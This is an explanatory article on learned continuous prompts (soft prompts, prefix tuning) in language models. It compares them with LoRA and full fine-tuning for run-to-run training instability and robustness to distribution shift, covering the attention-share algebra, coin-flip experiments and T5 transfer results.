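# Learned continuous prompts: robustness to changed inputs and instability in training

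## Learned prompts, changed inputs and two kinds of instability

A soft prompt, or continuous prompt, is a short sequence of trained vectors fed to a large neural network alongside the ordinary input to make it carry out a particular task. Gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, sets the values in those vectors from examples of the task and leaves the network itself unchanged. The best-known versions date from 2021 and worked on language models, and researchers have since applied the idea to models that take images. The main appeal of soft prompts is that one copy of a large model can serve any number of tasks, with only a small file of numbers stored for each.

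Two separate complaints recur about soft prompts, and discussions often conflate them. The first is that repeating the same training can produce a good prompt one time and a poor one the next. The second is that a prompt that does well on inputs like its training data can do badly on other kinds of input. A remedy for one problem may not help with the other.

### From words to trained vectors

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It first replaces each token with its embedding, a vector of fixed width stored in a table called the embedding matrix. All later steps are arithmetic on vectors. Successive layers combine the vectors using billions of numerical weights learned in the model's original training, and the last layer gives a probability for every possible next token.

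Since the layers only ever receive vectors, those vectors need not stand for real words. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, built their method on this. They took T5, a family of text-to-text models from Google, and froze it, meaning that none of its weights could change. An input of $n$ tokens becomes, after the lookup, a matrix $X$ with $n$ rows and $e$ columns, where $e$ is the width of an embedding. Prompt tuning places a second matrix $P$ in front of it, with $p$ rows of the same width:

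$$[P; X] \in \mathbb{R}^{(p+n)\times e}$$

The model then processes all $p+n$ rows as though every one of them came from text.

Training needs examples with known answers. Suppose the task is to decide whether two questions mean the same thing, and the right answer for some pair is the word "duplicate". Write that answer as tokens $y_1,\dots,y_k$, and let $\theta$ stand for the frozen weights. Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy*, set out the loss as a sum with one term for each token of the answer:

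$$\text{loss}(P) = -\log \Pr\nolimits_\theta(y_1 \mid [P;X]) - \log \Pr\nolimits_\theta(y_2 \mid [P;X],\, y_1) - \dots - \log \Pr\nolimits_\theta(y_k \mid [P;X],\, y_1,\dots,y_{k-1})$$

The loss is low when the model gives the right answer a high probability. At each step, the training program works back through every frozen layer to compute how a small change in each entry of $P$ would affect the loss. It then changes only $P$, moving it slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Once training ends, $P$ stays the same for every input.

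A learned prompt has far fewer trained numbers than the model has weights. In T5-XXL, the largest T5 model, an embedding has 4,096 entries, so a prompt of 5 vectors holds 20,480 trained numbers. The model has 11 billion weights, roughly 540,000 for each trained number. Lester and colleagues' default of 100 vectors comes to about 410,000 numbers.

Training $P$ also requires starting values, called its initialisation. Lester and colleagues tried random numbers, the embeddings of common words, and the embeddings of the answer words. The starting values and the order of the training examples usually depend on a random seed, a number that fixes the random choices in a run so that others can reproduce it.

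Most experiments compare prompt tuning with at least one closely related method. In the table below, attention is the operation by which each position in a sequence uses information from the others.

| Method | What training changes | Where the change acts |
|---|---|---|
| Written prompt | Nothing; a person or a search program picks the words | The input text |
| Prompt tuning | $p$ vectors of width $e$ | The input layer, beside the embedded text |
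| Prefix tuning | A set of vectors for every layer | The attention operation in every layer |
| LoRA | Two thin matrices for each selected weight matrix | Inside the selected weight matrices |
| Full fine-tuning | Every weight | The whole model |

A written prompt can only use the vectors of real tokens, whereas $P$ can hold any values. In *Prefix-Tuning*, Li and Liang (2021) trained vectors for every layer, containing about 0.1% as many numbers as the model has weights. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) left the input alone and adjusted the weights indirectly. For a frozen $d \times k$ weight matrix $W_0$, LoRA (low-rank adaptation) trains a $d \times r$ matrix $B$ and an $r \times k$ matrix $A$, and the model uses $W_0 + BA$ in place of $W_0$. The rank $r$ is small, so $A$ and $B$ hold few numbers. $B$ starts at zero, so training begins from the original model.

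LoRA and full fine-tuning change the function that the model applies to its input, whereas a soft prompt changes only the input. Lester and colleagues therefore expected soft prompts to cope well with unfamiliar inputs, since a prompt that cannot change the model's general knowledge of language is less able to memorise the quirks of one dataset. Their T5 experiments gave this idea some support. Training can still be unstable, however. Li and Liang found that vectors trained directly were very sensitive to initialisation and to the learning rate (the size of each training step), and Hu and colleagues also found prefix tuning hard to optimise. Four years later, *A Survey on Prompt Tuning* (Li, Su and Collier, 2025) still listed difficult convergence and dependence on starting values among the weaknesses of prompt tuning.

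### Current uses

LoRA has not entirely displaced soft prompts, so the question still matters in practice. In *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026), researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Apple adapted Qwen3-VL, a model that takes images and text, to find objects in aerial, industrial and medical pictures, using ten labelled images for each collection. One to three trained vectors reached an average detection score of 14.2 out of 100, level with the best of six LoRA settings, which trained 174.6 million parameters. A specialist detector trained on the same images scored 35.7. With LoRA, the model lost 35% of its accuracy at answering general questions about pictures. The soft prompt caused no such loss, because an operator can leave it out for those questions.

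Janusko and colleagues used soft prompts to tune model judges, language models that grade the replies of other systems. They trained on 9,615 shopping chatbot replies that people had rated from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and personalisation. Each of four frozen models agreed better with the human raters on all three scales with 32 trained vectors than with a short written rubric alone.

In *Don't Start Over*, Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) study recommendation systems that keep a separate soft prompt for each user, which can mean tens of thousands of prompts for one model. Learned prompts can also store documents. *Cartridges* (2025) replaces a long document with a trained prefix that takes up far less memory, and *Cartridges at Scale* (2026) extends the method to large collections. In all these settings, someone trains a prompt once on a limited sample and then relies on it for new inputs.

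### Ways in which inputs change

Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a prompt met in training and those it meets in use. Inputs from the same source as the training data are in-distribution; inputs from elsewhere are out-of-distribution. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, a benchmark of ten datasets with shifts that arise in practice, treat data as a mixture of domains such as hospitals, regions or users. If $D_d$ is the distribution of examples within domain $d$, then

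$$D_{\text{train}} = \sum_d q_d D_d, \qquad D_{\text{test}} = \sum_d q'_d D_d$$

and the shift lies in the difference between the weights $q_d$ and $q'_d$.

When the test data come from domains absent from training, the subject matter or style is new, but the possible answers stay the same. For example, a tumour detector may be used at a hospital that supplied no training slides. Li and Liang ran a similar test with language by training prefixes to describe data tables from nine categories, such as monuments, and then testing them on tables from five others.

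The proportions of the domains can also change without any new domain appearing. One WILDS model, which labels land use in satellite images, was right 55.3% of the time in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa. If African images made up a tenth of a set drawn from these two regions, overall accuracy would be about 53%. If they made up half, it would be about 44%.

New classes are a harder change because the correct answer was missing from training. This is common with models that classify a picture by comparing it with written class names, since a user can add a name at any time. For this reason, *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports accuracy on novel classes separately.

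The wording of an input may change while its meaning stays the same. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?*, tested LoRA-tuned summarisers with typing errors, deletions, synonyms and paraphrases, and warn that an answer can stay similar overall while one name or conclusion changes. Input length matters too, because a prompt trained on single sentences may later be prepended to several pages of text.

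Finally, the model itself may change. This is not strictly a change in the inputs, but it affects users in much the same way. Zhao and colleagues describe all user prompts as obsolete once the operator replaces the model. They propose a small network that converts old prompts into new ones. On one set of Amazon reviews, training this network took about half an hour, compared with 24 hours to retrain every user's prompt. *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts* (2026) also assumes that soft prompts do not normally transfer between models. The Qwen3-VL study found a partial exception. Its prompts raised the original model's average score from 10.8 to 14.7, although this gain is slightly inflated because the researchers used test data to choose the position of the vectors. The same vectors, loaded unchanged into the newer Qwen3.5-9B, raised the average score from 9.9 to 10.7, about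 a fifth of the original gain, but made the newer model worse on industrial images.

Real shifts tend to mix these kinds. Janusko and colleagues tested the toxicity prompts from their shopping data on ToxiGen, a collection of isolated statements with no customer or conversation, rated by a different group of people. They measured agreement with a coefficient that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. For Llama 3.1 8B, it was about 0.75 on the shopping data and 0.41 on ToxiGen. The prompt still helped on ToxiGen, reducing the average error in the model's ratings from 2.4 points to 1.2. A prompt can perform much worse under shift and still be better than no prompt, so the untuned model belongs in any such comparison.

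Deliberate attacks are a different problem, because an attacker searches for inputs that make a model fail and needs to find only one. The shifts described here arise without anyone searching for them, so average accuracy on the new inputs is a sensible measure.

### Measuring the two faults

Words such as "robust" and "reliable" blur the distinction between the two kinds of instability. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) calls an adaptation method reliable if its behaviour stays stable under repeated trials, varied inputs and changed conditions within a domain. A method could fail to meet this definition in different ways, as four invented methods show. Each has three training runs that differ only in the random seed, and the figures are percentages of correct answers.

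| Invented method | Familiar inputs, three runs | Changed inputs, three runs | Standard deviation, familiar inputs | Average loss under shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90, 91, 89 | 87, 88, 86 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 90, 91, 89 | 61, 60, 59 | 1 | 30 |
| C | 94, 70, 82 | 92, 68, 80 | 12 | 2 |
| D | 94, 70, 82 | 66, 45, 54 | 12 | 27 |

Method B gives nearly the same result in every training run, but it loses 30 points when the inputs change. Method C's results vary widely from one training run to the next, though each resulting prompt keeps almost all of its accuracy on changed inputs. Testing C on new inputs after a single run that happened to go well would make it look like the best of the four methods.

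Run-to-run instability is the variation between such repeated runs. The usual measure is the standard deviation. For $m$ runs with accuracies $a_1,\dots,a_m$ and mean $\bar a$,

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{i=1}^{m}(a_i-\bar a)^2}$$

A standard deviation of one point is small when the average score is 80 but large when it is 5. Dividing the standard deviation by the mean gives the coefficient of variation, $s/\bar a$, which can be compared between easy and hard tasks. It is about 1% for methods A and B and about 15% for C and D. The coefficient becomes unreliable when the mean is close to zero, so the Qwen3-VL study left out a set of dental images on which the prompts scored almost zero.

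The worst run is the lowest score among the repeats, which is 70 for both C and D. It is worth reporting with the standard deviation because training sometimes fails outright. In *Measuring the Instability of Fine-Tuning*, Du and Nguyen (2023) fully fine-tuned two older language models at deliberately high learning rates, and between 9 and 13 of every 20 runs failed. An average over such runs describes neither the successes nor the failures, and a user who trains once will get one or the other.

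Du and Nguyen also point out that the standard deviation of scores can miss instability. If one run is correct on only the first half of a test and another on only the second half, both score 50% and the standard deviation is zero, even though their answers differ on every example. Pairwise disagreement detects this by measuring the share of test examples on which two runs give different answers, averaged over all pairs of runs.

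The accuracy gap under shift is the average accuracy on familiar inputs minus the average accuracy on changed ones. Choosing the baseline is difficult because part of this gap may come from the changed inputs being harder in themselves. Koh and colleagues give the example of a program that finds heads of wheat in photographs, trained on European fields and tested on North American ones. If the wheat in the test fields grows more densely, even a program trained on those fields would score lower. They prefer to keep the test photographs fixed and compare training with and without added examples from the new region. Accuracy was 63.3% with the added examples and 49.6% without, a gap of 13.7 points. Many studies lack the labelled data for this comparison. They can instead compare two methods on the same changed inputs, which shows which method is more accurate there but not how much accuracy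 either has lost.

The spread between runs can depend on the inputs. In the WILDS task of spotting toxic online comments, repeated runs of the same model averaged 92.2% accuracy overall, with a standard deviation of 0.1. On the demographic group where the model did worst, accuracy averaged 56.0%, with a standard deviation of 3.6. The runs would have looked interchangeable to anyone who checked only overall accuracy.

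## Why a fixed prompt acts differently on different inputs

A soft prompt contains the same numbers for every input, but its effect on the model varies with the input, largely because of how attention works. All the language models in this field are transformers, networks built from layers of attention. Each layer has several attention heads working in parallel, and each head computes, for every position, a weighted average of vectors from the positions available to it. The weights add up to one, so any weight on the prompt reduces the weight on the input.

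### The prompt's share of attention

At every position, a head multiplies the current vector by learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. To update one position, it scores that position's query $q$ against each available key $k_j$ by computing $q \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of a key. The softmax function turns these scores into weights by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the total. The head's output is the weighted average of the values.

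Suppose there are $p$ prompt positions with scores $a_i$ and values $u_i$, and $n$ input positions with scores $s_j$ and values $v_j$. Write the two parts of the softmax total as

$$Z_P = \sum_{i=1}^{p} e^{a_i}, \qquad Z_X = \sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{s_j}$$

The head's output is then

$$\frac{\sum_i e^{a_i}u_i + \sum_j e^{s_j}v_j}{Z_P+Z_X}$$

Multiplying and dividing the first sum by $Z_P$, and the second by $Z_X$, turns this into

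$$(1-\lambda)\,h_X + \lambda\,h_P, \qquad \lambda = \frac{Z_P}{Z_P+Z_X}$$

Here $h_X$ is the head's attention over the input alone, and $h_P$ is its attention over the prompt alone. The prompt's share of the softmax total, $\lambda$, sets the proportions of the two. He, Ma and colleagues (2021) derived this form for prefix tuning in *Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning* to compare it with other methods.

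The share $\lambda$ depends on the input in two ways. $Z_X$ grows when there are more input tokens or when some of them match the query well. $Z_P$ also changes, because the query comes from the input. The same trained vectors can therefore have a strong effect on one input and a weak effect on another. Within a single input, $\lambda$ also differs between heads, layers and positions.

In an invented example, ten prefix vectors each have a score of 1 and every input token has a score of 0, so $Z_P = 10e \approx 27.2$ and $Z_X = n$. With 20 input tokens, $\lambda$ is $27.2/47.2$, or about 0.58. With 500 tokens, it is $27.2/527.2$, or about 0.05. Content can matter as much as length. If one of the 20 tokens has a score of 5, $Z_X$ rises to about 167 and $\lambda$ falls from 0.58 to 0.14.

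Training can compensate for length, but only for the lengths that occur in training. To keep $\lambda$ at 0.58 on inputs of 500 tokens, each prefix score in the example would have to rise from 1 to about 4.2. On a 20-token input, those higher scores would give the prefix 97% of the weight. In a real model, scores vary widely from token to token, so length alone does not determine $\lambda$.

LoRA has no such share of attention. In the notation of He and colleagues, the model multiplies LoRA's correction by a constant and adds the result to its own output. The correction varies with the input, but a longer input does not dilute it.

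In *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a similar trade-off for written prompts. They prove that if a transformer cannot solve a long task unaided, a prompt much shorter than the task will probably not help. With a prompt much longer than the task, the model will probably give the same answer to every query of the same length that ends in the same token. Prompts whose length grows in proportion to the task avoid both problems. The proofs cover only real tokens, and length is relative to the answers the model has to write, so they support the account of $\lambda$ by analogy. Yu and colleagues also show that the number of training examples must grow roughly in step with prompt length for success on them to carry over to new examples from the same source.

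### When the prompt also responds to the input

In prefix tuning, training sets the keys and values directly in every layer, so they are the same for all inputs. Prompt tuning fixes only the prompt vectors at the input layer, and the model computes the later keys and values at the prompt positions. Whether those also stay the same across inputs depends on where the prompt sits and which positions can attend to which others.

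In GPT-2, Llama and most current language models, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. The input therefore cannot change the keys and values of a prompt at the very front, in any layer, so an operator can compute them once and store them.

In T5's encoder, the half of the model that processes the input, each prompt position takes in information from the text, so its keys and values differ between inputs from the second layer onwards. Jiang, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Efficient Tuning Methods from a Unified Perspective*, write the new vector at a prompt position as another weighted average, with weight $1-\beta$ on attention over the prompt and $\beta$ on attention over the input. In T5, the input therefore affects both the prompt's share of attention and the vectors at the prompt positions. The same is true in a left-to-right model when the prompt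 comes after part of the input, such as an image in Qwen3-VL.

A prompt that receives information from the input can pick out the relevant parts of it. Oymak, Rawat and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Attention in Prompt-tuning*, study this in a single attention layer, training one prompt vector together with a small output layer. In each input, some tokens carry information about the label and the rest are noise. Their example is a picture of several birds of one type against a background, where the task is to name the type. All the bird tokens share a component. The researchers prove that the first few steps of gradient descent align the prompt with that component, so attention concentrates on the birds.

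This could help under distribution shift, since the prompt finds the birds by their content, wherever they are in the picture. But the common component must be the same in training and in use. If the background in new pictures also had this component, the prompt would collect information from the background.

### Selecting old skills and learning new ones

The formula for $\lambda$ also implies that, within one layer, a prefix can scale down all the attention on the input but cannot move attention from one input token to another. The ratio of the attention weights on any two input tokens $j$ and $k$ is $e^{s_j}/e^{s_k}$ with or without a prefix, because $Z_P$ appears only in the denominator that both weights share. Full fine-tuning can change this ratio because it changes the matrices that produce the queries and keys.

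*Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) shows that, in a one-layer transformer, this restriction can make prompt tuning fail on a dataset of only two examples. The two inputs share a token whose query is the same in both, so at that token the prompt pulls both outputs towards the same vector $h_P$, and only the strength of the pull differs. If the correct answers require the outputs to move in unrelated directions, no prompt can produce both. Adding more prompt vectors doesn't help, because it changes $h_P$ in the same way for both inputs.

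In *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (first posted in October 2023), Petrov, Torr and Bibi concluded from the same algebra that a prefix only biases the output of attention, so it can bring out or combine skills the model already has but cannot teach it a new one. With several prefix vectors, the direction of the bias could in principle vary with the input, but in the trained prefixes they examined, attention was divided among the prefix vectors in nearly the same proportions for every input.

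They tested the idea on small transformers trained to process lists of digits. In four of the five comparisons below, pretraining mixed four tasks in equal parts: sorting upwards, sorting downwards, adding one to each digit, and adding two to each digit. Nothing in the input indicated which task to do.

| Pretraining | New target | Correct with a trained prefix | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
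| Sorting upwards only, 1 layer | Sorting downwards | 0% | Full fine-tuning: 85% |
| Four tasks, 1 layer | Any one of the four | 90–98% | Before tuning: 22–25% |
| Four tasks, 40 layers | Sorting upwards, then adding one | 93% | Before tuning: 0% |
| Four tasks, 40 layers | Replacing each digit with its number of occurrences | 1% | Before tuning: 0% |
| Four tasks, 4 layers | Replacing each digit with its number of occurrences | 0% | LoRA: 92% |

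The one-layer model shows how a constant bias can select a task. After pretraining on all four tasks, one of its heads gave most weight to the largest digits first, another to the smallest, and two followed the order of the list. Pretraining had therefore already produced the patterns each task needed, and the prefix only had to bias the later computation towards one result. Counting occurrences required a pattern that pretraining had not produced. In the last comparison, LoRA and the prefix had the same number of trained values, so the prefix's small size alone does not explain its failure.

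The argument is strongest for a single layer. Each layer's output is the next layer's input, so a prefix in layer 1 alters the vectors from which layer 2 computes its scores. Petrov and colleagues show in a simplified two-layer model that layer 2's attention pattern does change with the input. They still expect deep models to be limited, because each term that the prefix adds depends on only one input position, whereas full fine-tuning can change how any pair of tokens match. They softened their claims in the version published in 2024, describing soft prompts as "potentially less expressive" than full fine-tuning instead of "strictly less expressive", and changing "cannot learn novel tasks" to "may not be able to".

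Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, agree that prefix tuning does badly in large models but dispute this explanation of why. After training on one example per class, LLaMA2-7B-Chat correctly identified the emotion in 5.6% of online comments with 32 prefix vectors and 36.2% with LoRA. But when they removed the prefix positions from the attention maps and rescaled the remaining weights to add up to one, the pattern over the real tokens had changed considerably. They attribute the weakness to the trade-off inside $\lambda$, where a long prefix leaves too little weight for the input and a long input leaves too little for the prefix.

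Their attention maps cover one example from each of two datasets and come from the last layer, where Petrov and colleagues also expect a change. The maps disprove the simple claim that a prefix never alters attention, but not the one-layer result or the digit experiments. Another of their measurements compares the vectors inside Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct before and after tuning, on a scale where 1 means a perfect match. The similarity was 0.88 with 16 prefix vectors, 0.82 with 32 and 0.80 with 64, against 0.998 for LoRA. Prefix tuning evidently changes the model's internal vectors much more than LoRA, and longer prefixes change them more. The comparison varied prefix length but not input length, so the claim about long inputs is supported only by the algebra.

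As a remedy, Wang and colleagues propose taking the prefix out of the softmax. Their method keeps the head's ordinary output at full weight and adds a separate term $\phi(q)^\top M$, where $M$ is a trained matrix and $\phi$ is a fixed function of the query. Accuracy on the emotion task rose to 45.2%. When they tested the tuned models on bank customers' queries, which they had not used in tuning, the method also struck a good balance between accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar tasks.

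These gains fit the diagnosis but do not establish it. The redesign also replaces a few vectors with a much more flexible matrix, and the experiments do not separate the effects of the two changes. They also used a constant learning rate of 0.00002. Li and Liang had found prefixes sensitive to the learning rate, so a different rate might have narrowed the gap.

### An experiment with coin flips

It is hard to know what skills a large model already has. In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by training small networks on coin flips, where the best possible prediction has an exact formula.

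In pretraining, each sequence of 100 flips came from a new coin. The coin's bias $\tau$, its probability of landing heads, was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The network had to predict every flip from the ones before it. If $h$ of the first $n$ flips were heads, the best estimate of the probability of heads on the next flip is

$$\frac{h+1}{n+2}$$

This is Bayesian inference. The predictor starts with a prior, which is a distribution over possible coins, and multiplies it by the probability of the observed flips under each coin. Rescaling the result to add up to one gives the posterior. Training drives a network towards predictions that match this calculation, and its weights stay fixed while it processes a sequence. A prompt placed before the first flip then acts as extra evidence.

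Genewein and colleagues froze the pretrained network and trained six prompt vectors on sequences of 50 coin flips from a new source. They tested the result on 2,048 sequences of 200 flips from the same source, and repeated each tuning run ten times with different random seeds. Their main measure was regret, the extra prediction loss compared with a predictor that knows the coin's true bias. They used a transformer with a single attention layer and an LSTM, an older kind of network that processes a sequence step by step without attention.

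The easier target was a single coin with a bias of 0.2. Prompt tuning made both networks predict as well as possible on sequences of up to 50 flips, and only slightly worse at 200. The researchers also tried all 64 possible prompts of six real flips, and none did as well. Six real flips leave the pretrained predictor's estimate too easy to shift. One head and five tails bring it to $2/8 = 0.25$, which is close to 0.2, but if the next four flips were heads, it would rise to $6/12 = 0.5$. Trained vectors, which do not correspond to any real flip, can put the network in a state that six real flips cannot reach.

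The good result at 200 flips is weaker evidence against dilution than it may seem. Even if the prompt's share of attention shrank as the sequence grew, the additional flips would make up for it, because they came from the same coin and supported the same answer. The researchers also tried prompt tuning on untrained transformers with random weights. Six trained vectors made such a network predict surprisingly well for 50 flips, but its predictions quickly got worse after that. A plausible explanation is that the prompt only had to adjust the pretrained network's existing method, which already worked on longer sequences, whereas in the untrained network it had to supply the method itself, from examples no longer than 50 flips.

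The harder target was a mixture in which each sequence came from a coin with a bias of either 0.2 or 0.8, with equal probability. Prompt tuning improved on the untuned network but did not reach the best possible predictions, even when the prompt was extended to 25 vectors. No other kind of prompt reached them either. Full fine-tuning reached the optimum on both networks, and LoRA reached it on the transformer, the only network it was applied to. Both methods still predicted well after more than 50 flips.

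### Why the mixture of two coins fails

Suppose that six of the first ten flips are heads. An ideal predictor for the mixture compares how probable this is under each coin:

$$\frac{0.8^6 \times 0.2^4}{0.2^6 \times 0.8^4} = \left(\frac{0.8}{0.2}\right)^2 = 16$$

The coin with a bias of 0.8 is 16 times as likely as the other, so the probability of heads on the next flip is $(16 \times 0.8 + 0.2)/17$, or about 0.76. The pretrained predictor, which allows for every bias, gives $7/12$, or about 0.58. Repeating the calculation for other counts shows how differently the two predictors respond to evidence.

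| Heads in ten flips | Ideal predictor for the mixture | Pretrained predictor |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| 7 | 0.80 | 0.67 |

To behave like the ideal predictor, the pretrained one would need a distribution over coins with two peaks, at 0.2 and at 0.8. Flips cannot produce that. After a prompt containing $a$ heads and $b$ tails, the posterior is proportional to $\tau^a(1-\tau)^b$, because the prior is flat. Its logarithm is

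$$a\log\tau + b\log(1-\tau)$$

plus a constant. Both terms curve downwards at every value of $\tau$, so their sum does too, and a curve that bends downwards everywhere has at most one peak. Changing the prompt changes $a$ and $b$, which moves or narrows the peak but never splits it. A balanced prompt makes matters worse. After three heads and three tails, followed by the same ten flips, the estimate is $10/18$, about 0.56, which is further from 0.76 than it was with no prompt at all.

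This proof covers prompts made of real flips but not trained vectors, which might in principle push the network into a state with two peaks. In the experiments, even 25 vectors did not do this.

Genewein and colleagues conclude from this analysis that if the target is a single task that pretraining covered, some prompt will make an ideal pretrained predictor nearly optimal for it. A prompt may fail when the target is a mixture of several tasks, even if pretraining covered every one of them, or when the target calls for behaviour unlike anything in pretraining. Sorting downwards would be new in this sense for a network that has only ever sorted upwards. A coin bias that never came up in pretraining would not count as new, because the network can already handle coins in general.

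The condition for success also suggests why a good prompt can be fragile. A prompt for the 0.2 coin works by making the predictor nearly certain of the bias. Genewein and colleagues lengthened the test sequences but did not change the coin, so the cost of that certainty does not show up in their results. It is easy to calculate for an ideal case. A predictor that always gives heads a probability of 0.2, when the true bias is 0.8, has an extra loss of

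$$0.8\log\frac{0.8}{0.2} + 0.2\log\frac{0.2}{0.8} = 0.6\log 4 \approx 0.83$$

per flip, using natural logarithms, or about 166 over 200 flips. The predictor with no prompt would have a total extra loss of only about 2, since it learns the bias from the first few dozen flips. A real soft prompt may leave the network less certain than this, and the loss would then be smaller.

### From small networks to large models

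Several theoretical results appear to contradict these limits, but according to the summary by Yu and colleagues, proofs of this kind rely on transformers designed for the purpose. Petrov and colleagues themselves construct a transformer in which a single prompt vector can specify any mapping from one input token to one output token. The vector works as a lookup table, and the weights read the right entry. The same three researchers extended the idea in *Prompting a pretrained transformer can be a universal approximator* (2024). These proofs show that attention itself does not prevent a prompt from controlling a model completely, but someone who wants to prompt Llama has to work with whatever weights its training on text produced.

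The coin results do not transfer directly either. The one-peak rule has exceptions even among ideal predictors. If pretraining had used only two coins, with biases of one third and two thirds, a prompt with equal numbers of heads and tails would leave both peaks in place. Genewein and colleagues also describe a predictor that treats its prompt as a small program, which can specify any mixture of coins. They call this construction artificial, but a large language model may resemble it somewhat, since it can follow a written description of a task. They suggest that a mixture over many programs may describe the largest models better than a mixture over coins does.

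The limit on new tasks is also hard to apply to large models. Nobody has a full description of the tasks implicit in a large model's training text, so it is hard to tell in advance whether a target task is new or an unusual combination of familiar ones. Real models also fall short of ideal Bayesian prediction because their size, data and training are finite. Soft prompts add to the uncertainty because trained vectors are unlike the inputs used in pretraining. Petrov and colleagues leave open how far their results on small networks apply to large ones.

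The explanations predict different patterns of failure. If dilution is the main problem, accuracy should fall as inputs get longer, even when their subject stays the same. If the model lacks a skill, the prompt should also fail on short inputs, including those it was trained on, while LoRA may succeed with the same number of trained values. If the prompt has narrowed the model to one task, accuracy should be high on the training source and fall when the source changes, and the untuned model may do better than the prompted one.

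## T5: prompts trained on Wikipedia questions and tested elsewhere

The belief that soft prompts cope well with unfamiliar inputs rests largely on two experiments that Lester and colleagues ran in 2021. They argued that freezing the weights preserves the model's general knowledge of language, and that a small prompt has little capacity to memorise a dataset's accidental cues, such as a word that happens to occur mostly beside one answer.

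Comparing soft prompts with LoRA could test the two parts of the explanation separately. LoRA also trains few values, so it too should memorise little, but it changes what the layers compute. If LoRA did as well as a soft prompt on unfamiliar inputs, the small number of trained values would be enough to explain the benefit.

### Six unfamiliar sets of questions

Lester and colleagues trained on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages in which each answer is copied from the passage, then tested on six other question sets without further training. They used only scores on held-out SQuAD questions to choose which stage of each training run to keep.

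The score is F1, which measures how far the words of the model's answer overlap with those of the correct one. If $P$ is the share of the model's words that are correct and $R$ is the share of the correct words that the model gave, then

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

If the correct answer has two words and the model gives a four-word answer containing both, then $P = 0.5$ and $R = 1$, so the F1 is 67 out of 100. The table gives means and standard deviations over repeated runs.

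| Test set | Source of the text | Full fine-tuning | Prompt tuning | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (familiar) | Wikipedia | 94.9 ± 0.2 | 94.8 ± 0.1 | −0.1 |
| TextbookQA | Textbooks | 54.3 ± 3.7 | 66.8 ± 2.9 | +12.5 |
| BioASQ | Biomedicine | 77.9 ± 0.4 | 79.1 ± 0.3 | +1.2 |
| RACE | Exams | 59.8 ± 0.6 | 60.7 ± 0.5 | +0.9 |
| RE | Wikipedia | 88.4 ± 0.1 | 88.8 ± 0.2 | +0.4 |
| DuoRC | Films | 68.9 ± 0.7 | 67.7 ± 1.1 | −1.2 |
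| DROP | Wikipedia | 68.9 ± 1.7 | 67.1 ± 1.9 | −1.8 |

Prompt tuning does better than full fine-tuning on four of the six new sets, and its average over all six is 2.0 points higher. That gain comes from TextbookQA, without which prompt tuning's average is 0.1 points lower. Both methods score far lower on the new sets than on SQuAD, by an average of 25 points for full fine-tuning and 23 for prompt tuning, although some of the new sets may simply be harder.

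The 12.5-point difference on TextbookQA is unlikely to be chance variation between runs, since the standard deviations are 3.7 and 2.9, but it comes from only one dataset. Lester and colleagues observe that prompt tuning gains more where the shift is larger, and point out that DROP, where it does worse, comes from Wikipedia like SQuAD. The pattern is loose, since RE also comes from Wikipedia but slightly favours the prompt, while DuoRC is about films but favours full fine-tuning.

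Scores from repeated prompt-tuning runs have a standard deviation of only 0.1 points on SQuAD but 2.9 on TextbookQA. Full fine-tuning shows the same pattern, with the standard deviation rising from 0.2 to 3.7. As with the toxic-comment models in WILDS, the runs score almost the same on the usual test but differ clearly on other inputs.

The other experiment used two collections of sentence pairs. The task in QQP is to decide whether two questions from Quora are duplicates, and the task in MRPC is to decide whether two sentences from the news are paraphrases. Lester and colleagues trained on each collection and tested on the other. F1 here combines precision and recall in finding the matching pairs.

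| Trained on | Tested on | Method | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QQP | MRPC | Full fine-tuning | 73.1 ± 0.9 | 81.2 ± 2.1 |
| QQP | MRPC | Prompt tuning | 76.3 ± 0.1 | 84.3 ± 0.3 |
| MRPC | QQP | Full fine-tuning | 74.9 ± 1.3 | 70.9 ± 1.2 |
| MRPC | QQP | Prompt tuning | 75.4 ± 0.8 | 69.7 ± 0.3 |

When trained on Quora questions and tested on news, the prompt clearly outperforms the fine-tuned model, by about three points. When trained on news and tested on Quora questions, its accuracy is slightly higher than the fine-tuned model's, but its F1 is slightly lower. Results also vary less between runs with prompts than with fine-tuning, even on the unfamiliar dataset.

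In the two experiments, prompt tuning was usually no worse than full fine-tuning on new kinds of text and was occasionally much better. Neither experiment included a method that trains few parameters but changes the model's layers, so we can't tell whether the result comes from training few parameters or from leaving the layers unchanged. The experiments also omitted the untuned model, so we can't tell how much of the prompt's benefit remains on the new text.

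### Model size, starting values and prompt length

Lester and colleagues also varied the size of T5 and the prompt's initialisation and length, with three training runs per setting. They measured the effects on SuperGLUE, a group of eight tests of English comprehension. Prompt tuning scored lower than full fine-tuning on the smaller models but matched it at 11 billion weights.

The other choices also mattered less in larger models. Most of the models needed more than one trained vector, and their scores rose substantially up to about 20 vectors and only slightly after that. The largest model did well with one. In small models, starting the vectors from random values gave much worse results than starting from the embeddings of common words, and the embeddings of the answer words worked best. These differences disappeared in the largest model.

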